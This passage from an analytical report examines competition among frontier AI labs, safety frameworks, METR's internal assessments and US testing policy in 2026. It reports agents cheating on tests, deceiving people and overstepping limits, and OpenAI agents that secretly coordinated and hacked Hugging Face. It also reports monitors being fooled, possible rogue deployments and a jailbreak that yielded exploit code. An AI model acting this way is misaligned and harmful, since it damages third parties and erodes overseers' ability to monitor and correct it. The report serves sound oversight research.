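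The companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models on the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5, 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 56% for people. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so adding rivals did not consistently raise or lower it.

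These rates are poor evidence of how companies behave. A sentence in the prompt about how much risk the company accepts could change a model's rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether another, smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

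*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

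When the labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06%, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%.

To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. For a racing lab, the required reduction in accumulated hazard is:

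N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that arrives a month later. κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% per month. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, and nearly all of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

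Several of these numbers are inputs, however. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% on research and then chose κ to produce that figure, so we can't use the model to estimate how strongly competition speeds up real labs. The model does produce the 69 months, but that result depends on the inputs. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule allows more research, and by Gan's formula the takeoff lasts about 48 months. The contest then explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65% (both figures average two ways of calculating the share). Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed.

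The model also offers little evidence on whether competition reduces safety work, because it fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. When Gan instead makes every lab devote 25% to safety research, the labs respond by racing faster. They put 75% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Restraint by a single lab achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does, because its rivals slow down only a little.

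### Promises that depend on rivals

Two frontier labs have said in writing that their precautions may depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that in this case "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm.

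To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a system, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the clause.

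The argument is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already get a particular piece of information from one model, a second model that gives it adds little harm. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a second unprotected model could be cheaper or find different flaws. The last condition also requires little when the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

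Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had a similar clause since version 2.0 (October 2024). If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk itself. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. It dropped the original policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

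Anthropic turned some of its strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic argued some precautions make sense only if other companies take them too, and that falling behind would itself be bad for safety. But Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to adopt a rival's safeguard if it worked better and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

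Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but doesn't seem wrong. The company's argument is also hard to test, because any lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can say the world is safer if it stays ahead, and several labs can believe this at once.

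### Late and missing system cards

Developers have sometimes released a model before its safety report. TechCrunch and other outlets covered several such cases in 2025.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

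GPT-4.1 is the most relevant case because OpenAI promoted it for coding. OpenAI said the model needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and said it had already tested the model. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, although it had not yet published the results.

A late report means that customers and outside researchers couldn't check the tests while people were already using the model. It doesn't prove that the tests were late or missing. These companies launched their models before publishing the reports, as we would expect if they were hurrying to keep up with rivals. But a company without rivals might also postpone a document that brings in no money.

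Competition helped expose one of these gaps when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4. All four cases came before SB 53's reporting rules took effect.

### When caution pays

Competition can also reward safety work. A business that gives an agent access to its code and passwords wants one that follows instructions, resists hidden commands and doesn't delete things. Cursor's security certificate appeals to such customers, and Cursor withdrew its Grok 4.5 promotion because users complained.

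But customers mainly pay for protection against harm to themselves. Suppose a longer test would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales. A serious incident would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else another $18 billion. The test pays for the developer only if it lowers the chance of an incident by at least:

50 million ÷ 2 billion = 2.5 percentage points

For society as a whole, the test is worth running if it lowers the chance by at least 0.25 points. If it lowers the chance by one point, society benefits but the developer loses money. The market therefore gives developers a fairly good reason to stop agents from wrecking their users' projects, but a much weaker reason to stop agents from helping someone attack a stranger. Some customers prefer weaker safeguards, because filters also block legitimate security work.

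Developers have nonetheless held models back because of the harm they could do to third parties. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its hacking ability, and did not sell a comparable model, Fable 5, until nine weeks later. That is longer than the leading developer typically stays ahead of its competitors. Codex was catching up with Claude Code during that time, so the delay may have cost Anthropic sales.

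Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview immediately but chose not to. This was a sacrifice, but it also served the company's interests. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research, and news of a model too dangerous to sell was good publicity. A hacking disaster caused by its product would also have hurt the company.

Anthropic has since done something similar on a larger scale. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it.

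This pause is the best evidence against the view that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. It is also striking because nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. But the pause is less than a week old, so we don't know how long it will last or what the company will lose by it. Pausing general release also doesn't necessarily slow research inside the company.

### A public ranking of cheating

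Safety is easier to sell if buyers can compare it across products. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

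All these developers compete in the same market, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates of Google's two models differ by a factor of eight. Two of the strongest models on the market have low rates, so competition doesn't force a developer to sell an agent that cheats.

Buyers also have good reason to care about cheating, because an agent that fakes a passing test leaves them with broken code. At the tracker's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 8 of 1,000 runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 628. Ordinary work probably prompts cheating less often than these scenarios do, but the difference between the models could easily outweigh a lower price once people have to check the results.

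OpenAI's record suggests that developers can reduce cheating quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for cheating in METR's June tests, but six months later an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. The tests were different, and OpenAI had reason to fix the fault even without bad publicity, so we can't conclude that public comparison caused the improvement.

A ranking can also lose its value once developers care about it. They could train their models on scenarios like those in the test without making the models more honest elsewhere. A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Keeping some scenarios secret would help with the first problem but not the second.

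It is too early to tell whether the tracker will change what customers buy. It is most likely to work for faults that hurt the buyer. A public ranking of how readily models help with cyberattacks could embarrass the worst developers, but it would also help attackers choose a model.

### How much can we blame on competition?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is the clearest case, because the company itself named competition as a cause. Companies have some reason to blame rivals for unpopular decisions, but this explanation fits the circumstances. Competition helps explain the weaker promise, but the decision does not show that Anthropic did less safety work. The company continued that work under the new policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three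 months before its own deadline.

Whether developers do less safety work also depends on how we count it. Suppose a lab uses its revenue from coding tools to double its safety staff, but releases models four times as often. It would then do twice as much safety work in total but half as much on each release. Competition could cause both changes. For someone deciding whether to trust a particular model, the work on that release matters more than the total, except where one piece of research protects several models.

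Researchers could isolate the effect of competition by comparing releases from the same lab. If competition shortens testing, a lab should test for less time when a rival is about to release a model. METR had half as long to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as it had to test GPT-5, and OpenAI released the newer model the day after Google released Gemini 3. That fits the prediction, but the newer model was also a smaller advance and arguably needed less testing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need testing dates for dozens of releases, which most developers don't publish.

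## Would regular testing inside the labs work better than testing before each release?

Testing before release makes sense for most misuse, because most criminals can't use a model until it goes on sale. A model that acts against its developer's wishes could be dangerous earlier, since the developer runs it before anyone else does. Regular testing inside the labs would cover that earlier period much better, but it wouldn't show whether the filters on a new coding agent work.

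### Harm before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier labs use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before a possible release. The models may work on the company's own code and on the experiments behind the next model, which gives them chances to do damage that they would have with few customers. METR made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It wanted labs to monitor their internal agents better, disclose dangerous capabilities, and protect whistleblowers.

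The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far. OpenAI was testing agents internally on tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the agents reasoned in messages to each other that the information they needed might be on an outside website. They first broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, apparently didn't find what they wanted, and went on to Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports from OpenAI's investigation that the activity leading up to the breach began in May, and that the main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

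OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had broken into another company's systems until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It traced both break-ins to the same tests only after that disclosure. It has since increased its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions.

A longer access window before release would not have prevented the attack, because the harm came from testing. Better monitoring might have, since about two months passed between the first activity and the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the important barrier. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote, according to Axios. OpenAI's agents did not need hostile long-term aims to cause harm, since they were trying to finish the tasks they had been set.

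### How METR would assess a whole developer

METR's alternative is to assess a developer, rather than a single model, at regular intervals. The assessment includes models that the developer has not released and may never release.

Evaluators need deeper access than they get before a typical release. They need to use the developer's most capable internal models and learn how its staff use them. With that access, METR proposes to study three subjects.

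The first is alignment. Evaluators review the developer's internal incidents for unintended actions by its agents. They also ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. For instance, if a developer penalises every lie it detects, a model may learn to be honest or to lie more skilfully, and the developer will record fewer lies in either case.

The second subject is control, meaning whether an agent that attempted serious harm would be caught. Evaluators can examine the developer's monitoring system and try to get past it. The third is how much AI is speeding up the developer's research, which also helps show how soon the other findings will be out of date.

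METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of judging near-term risk across the industry. Each judgement has to hold until the next assessment.

This approach would suit a company like Cursor, which releases checkpoints too often for outsiders to test each one. Evaluators could instead examine how the company chooses its training rewards, who checks the models for bad behavior, and what would make it withdraw a checkpoint.

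### What the pilot found

METR tried out the method in February and March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What could internal agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' accounts of how they used agents | They completed software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
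| Would they attempt harm? | Public and private reports of incidents, and cheating in METR's tests | They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits on hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Could they succeed? | Information about monitoring systems, and tests of models without written reasoning | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could be fooled |

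METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down.

Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had seen these. METR judged that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same, because they had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

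METR's reassuring finding may not have held for long. By September, GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Planning an attack on a monitor is a different skill, but the assumption behind the finding now needs retesting.

METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. The events at OpenAI fit METR's finding that agents overstep limits to finish hard tasks, but they took place from May to July, after the pilot had ended and before METR's next exercise began in August. Periodic assessments can find weak monitoring before an incident, but labs still need monitoring between assessments.

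### What the second exercise added

Between August and October, METR studied one company, Anthropic, and estimated that the pace of improvement there had roughly doubled. METR also compared Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's own account of its dangers, with a large amount of private data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

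Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can check whether its argument is coherent, but they can't easily discover an incident that the company left out.

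On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

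OpenAI also let outsiders test its monitoring system. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. The outside testing may not fully explain the change, since the Hugging Face incident had already given OpenAI a strong reason to make it. Still, no test of a finished model would have revealed that these runs were unmonitored.

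### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's most critical review was of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 as very low. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave some other answer, and four ended up in the lowest category. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

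METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains why this evidence was inadequate. The sample was small, and staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule the danger in or out. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

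METR also found a gap in the argument. AI doesn't have to fully automate research to speed it up dangerously. If agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, progress could be far faster even if people still chose the direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have drawn on those months of use when it released the model.

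Anthropic responded with more information and planned changes to its report. METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect the changes it expected, and dropped two objections, including the one about the missing answer. The main finding stayed the same. METR also recommended that future surveys include an option such as "below 1%", which would take Anthropic almost no effort.

### Quick tests of every checkpoint

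Automated tests can cover some of the time between assessments, because developers can run them on every checkpoint, including those they never release. Anthropic's August report included a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Testing only before each release could have missed Model 2's higher score.

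Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose a quick test wrongly flags 1% of harmless checkpoints, and a company ships 144 checkpoints a month, the most that Cursor's cycle allows. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is:

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ = 0.76

Staff could easily investigate one or two false alarms a month, but with twenty such tests they would face about 29 a month and might begin to ignore them.

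Repetition can make a weak test more useful. If a test has a 20% chance of noticing a real problem in one checkpoint, and the problem persists, the chance of noticing it within ten checkpoints is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Ten checkpoints take Cursor about two days. But the calculation works only if the test misses problems by chance. A test that never creates the situation in which a problem appears will miss it every time. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview had this weakness because the automated tests could not imitate the long working sessions in which the later incidents happened.

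### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a model to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before it released Fable 5 to the public.

Real use generates far more sessions than a test can. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 100,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of producing at least one case. A thousand early customers who each run 100 sessions a day would produce about one case a day. Even if the developer's monitoring caught only half of these cases, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one within six days.

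METR's judgement of Opus 4.6 shows how much this sort of evidence can add, even though that model went straight to the public. After nearly three months, somebody would probably have noticed if it had automated a whole field of research. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence about hacking, because attackers don't report that a model helped them. Vetted partners are also unlikely to attack anyone, so the early stages mostly reveal accidents.

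Staged release works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. That rules it out for open-weight models, since people keep the copies they have downloaded.

### Models that appear between reports

Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. By the time METR published its reviews in October and November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The February report went out of date even faster. When METR officially began its review on 6 March, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a model the report did not cover, for ten days.

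If a developer reports every six months, with a month's delay each time, its latest published evidence will be seven months old just before the next report. Suppose time horizons double every 130 days. Over those seven months, or 213 days, they would grow by a factor of:

2^(213/130) = 3.1

A report can cover later models if it sets limits on how different they may be. METR (2025) describes how Anthropic tried this in its pilot report of summer 2025, in which it assessed Opus 4 and 4.1 and claimed that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope might include any model with less than twice the time horizon of those assessed, if the monitoring stayed the same. At the pace above, new models would exceed that scope after a little over four months, and the developer would then need a new assessment, even if the next one were scheduled for later.

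Evaluators who stay inside the company could help apply such a rule. They might hear about a stronger internal model on the day staff start using it, and could check whether the old conclusion still holds. They couldn't repeat the whole assessment each time, but they would at least know when it was out of date.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR relies on donations and free access to models rather than fees from developers. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

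The work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff for 11 weeks. Two such exercises a year at each of five labs would need this many full-time people:

2.5 × 11/52 × 2 × 5 = 5.3

If assessing alignment and control each took as much work as assessing research speed, the total would be about 16 people. The earlier estimate for four-week tests of every release was 100 people, although that group would also test each product for misuse. Even so, if expert staff are scarce, regular assessments look like an efficient way to use them.

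Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff.

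METR can manage some of these conflicts by disclosing them and keeping people with close ties off particular projects, but it can't fix its lack of authority by itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. However, a bank can't remove supervisors because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily.

### What evaluators can publish

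Developers have good reason to keep some evidence private, because details of training could help rivals and details of monitoring could help attackers. An evaluator that works with several labs is also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

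Anthropic's powers over METR's text have varied, as three publications from 2026 show.

| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's powers | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research, May | The report, private supplements and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of misalignment, October | The internal report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
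| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had the deepest access for the publication with the most redactions. Evaluators who see more secrets have more material that the developer may want to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. A veto can also influence a text without the developer using it, if evaluators soften a criticism to make sure it is published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the October text.

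According to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the terms announced in October. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that trusted evaluators are not enough, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can apply established rules to private accounts, but an AI evaluator has to make judgements that other experts might dispute, and those experts need the evidence to do so properly. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that evaluators currently have to justify each piece of information before they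 can share it.

This objection is strongest for the November assessment, where the answer depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. One compromise would be to publish the redacted evidence after a delay. A typical lead lasts less than two months, so benchmark scores from unreleased models would probably be of little use to rivals after six months. Training methods could stay valuable for longer, so the developer might need to keep those private.

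## Can governments or agreements between labs make time for testing?

METR and other outside evaluators work inside a lab only with the lab's consent, and a lab that delays a release to wait for their results puts only itself at a disadvantage. A typical lead on Epoch AI's capability index lasts 48 days. Suppose one lab would take the lead on day 0 and a rival would overtake it on day 48. If only the first lab waits 28 days for tests, it leads for 20 days. If both wait 28 days, it still leads for 48 days, from day 28 to day 76, though users get every model four weeks later.

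Many proposals would therefore bind every lab to a common rule. In Gan's model of the race, restraint by one lab achieves only about a quarter as much as such a rule.

### Five US measures in 2026

The US government took five steps in 2026 that affect testing, but none of them requires all labs to wait.

| Measure | Testing time before release | Evaluator capacity | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
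| Testing agreements, 5 May | Early access, length not announced | Government testers reach three more companies | None |
| Executive order, 2 June | Up to 30 days, voluntary | New classified tests, no new money | None |
| Export controls, 12 June | None | None directly | Yes, used on models already on sale |
| White House framework, August | 30 days, voluntary | Officials from several agencies | None known |
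| White House Accord, 29 September | None | An outside auditor for each company | None |

The May agreements gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. Developers may supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Evaluators then don't have to get around the safeguards before measuring what a model can do.

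### Up to 30 days

President Trump refused to sign a first draft of the executive order on 21 May because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reports. The draft included a 90-day review, which The Next Web describes as mandatory but EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes as voluntary. According to EDUCAUSE, industry representatives had objected that 90 days would slow product releases.

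Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later than these partners do, so the government could have it for longer than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe. For example, if partners had a model for a month before the public, the government could have it for two months.

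The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a lab that offered three would still be taking part. The full 30 calendar days contain about 21 business days, which would roughly match the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate. The government gets this time, and nothing in the order gives METR or Apollo a longer window.

The order addresses only the danger from hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model would not be covered for being unusually good at helping with biological weapons or at deceiving its developer.

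The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources agencies will have for the technical work. If five labs each released a model every six weeks and gave the government the full 30 days to review it, the government would be reviewing three or four models at any time.

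Lawyers writing on Mondaq suggest that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damaging its reputation and facing closer national security scrutiny. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed what that scrutiny could involve.

### Fable 5 leaves the market for 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known time the US has used export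 controls in this way.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

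If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to reduce the hacking ability available to people, since the other models stayed available and nobody can withdraw Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. But the government may also have acted because officials could not know on 12 June whether a method that unlocked one minor ability would lead to a more serious one.

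Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

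The episode allowed 18 days for repairs and retesting, but only after the model had been on sale for three days. It also restricted only one company, while its rivals kept selling. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new frontier releases, since none can make safeguards that nobody can get around. The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

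Such a process would need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. A government that used such a scale could tell developers in advance what would lead to a recall.

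Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, help from its technical staff, and a lot of computing power. This would ease the resource shortage that the Congressional Research Service pointed out. But the government would then rely partly on a developer's staff and computers to test that developer's models, much as METR relies on free access.

### Rules that only some companies have read

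The White House finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it, though companies that attended a meeting on 4 August could review it. An official had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and employees' access would be limited, though Axios does not specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the lab's own staff, it would also delay internal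 use, which no other measure in this section does.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This avoids spending part of a short testing window on an early checkpoint, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the government finds.

By then the government was already reviewing models without a published procedure. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

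There is a sensible reason to keep the hacking test's questions secret: a developer that knew the test in detail could train its model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the length of the review, the kinds of model covered or how the government chooses trusted partners. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework. It was still unpublished a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

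### An accord about audits

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

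Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies do not have to publish their audits. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the agreement's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

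Gan's main objection is that the accord covers safety but doesn't limit speed. Each lab still gains as much from being first, so in the model the race continues at the same pace. If audits make safety research more productive, the labs go somewhat faster. With safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

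This example still supports audits, because the labs' extra speed cancels only about a quarter of the benefit. Gan's model does not measure how well audits work. An auditor might find something serious enough for the board to postpone a release, which would slow that lab directly.

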